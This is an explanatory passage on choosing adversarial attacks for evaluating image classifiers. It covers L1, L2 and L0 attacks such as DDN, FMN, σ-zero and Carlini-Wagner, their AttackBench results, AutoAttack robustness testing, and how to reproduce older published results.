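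For L1, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) chose the gradient attacks APGD, FMN and SLIDE in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few pixel values. Shirian and colleagues limited the change to any one value and found that, in 18 tests on ordinary networks, a limit of 32 grey levels or less typically preserved 97% of the attacks' success. The limit had to apply throughout the search, because clipping the finished perturbation instead reduced the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more. Adding a constraint to a Carlini and Wagner attack is likely to cause a similar problem, as the results on rounding suggest.

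### Choosing an attack

DDN is a good first choice for estimating the smallest L2 perturbation. It needs about 2,000 queries, doesn't require a search for c, and did well on all five networks in *AttackBench*. If the result will support a claim that a defence works, the 4,000-query ensemble is better, followed by a larger ensemble if the estimate is still falling. On a network with a few dozen hidden units, an exact solver can find the true minimum.

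Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack remains useful when the attacker has to satisfy several conditions at once, such as fooling both a classifier and a detector, because the attacker can add each condition to the loss as another penalty. FMN and DDN can also use a combined loss, but they adjust the length of the change after each success or failure, so the attacker has to define success for all the conditions together.

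For L0, σ-zero is the best choice. Its mean score on CIFAR-10 in *AttackBench* was 98.4, against 85.3 for second-place FMN, and it receives 3,200 of the 4,000 queries in the L0 ensemble. Comparing with older L0 results requires recounting the changes in pixels.

Testers usually measure robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size with AutoAttack, which makes their results comparable with the RobustBench leaderboard. At the standard sizes, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the new ensembles for L∞, but for L2 the ensembles are at least as strong and usually stronger. A new defence also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

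To reproduce an older result, a tester needs the original Carlini and Wagner attack, because a stronger one wouldn't show whether that result can be repeated. The tester has to match the software version, the number of values of c, the iterations for each, the confidence κ, the choice of targets and the treatment of failed images. If the older paper doesn't give these settings, running the attack with both 1,000 and 10,000 iterations shows how much the result depends on the iteration count. Running DDN on the same images then shows whether the old figure was too high.
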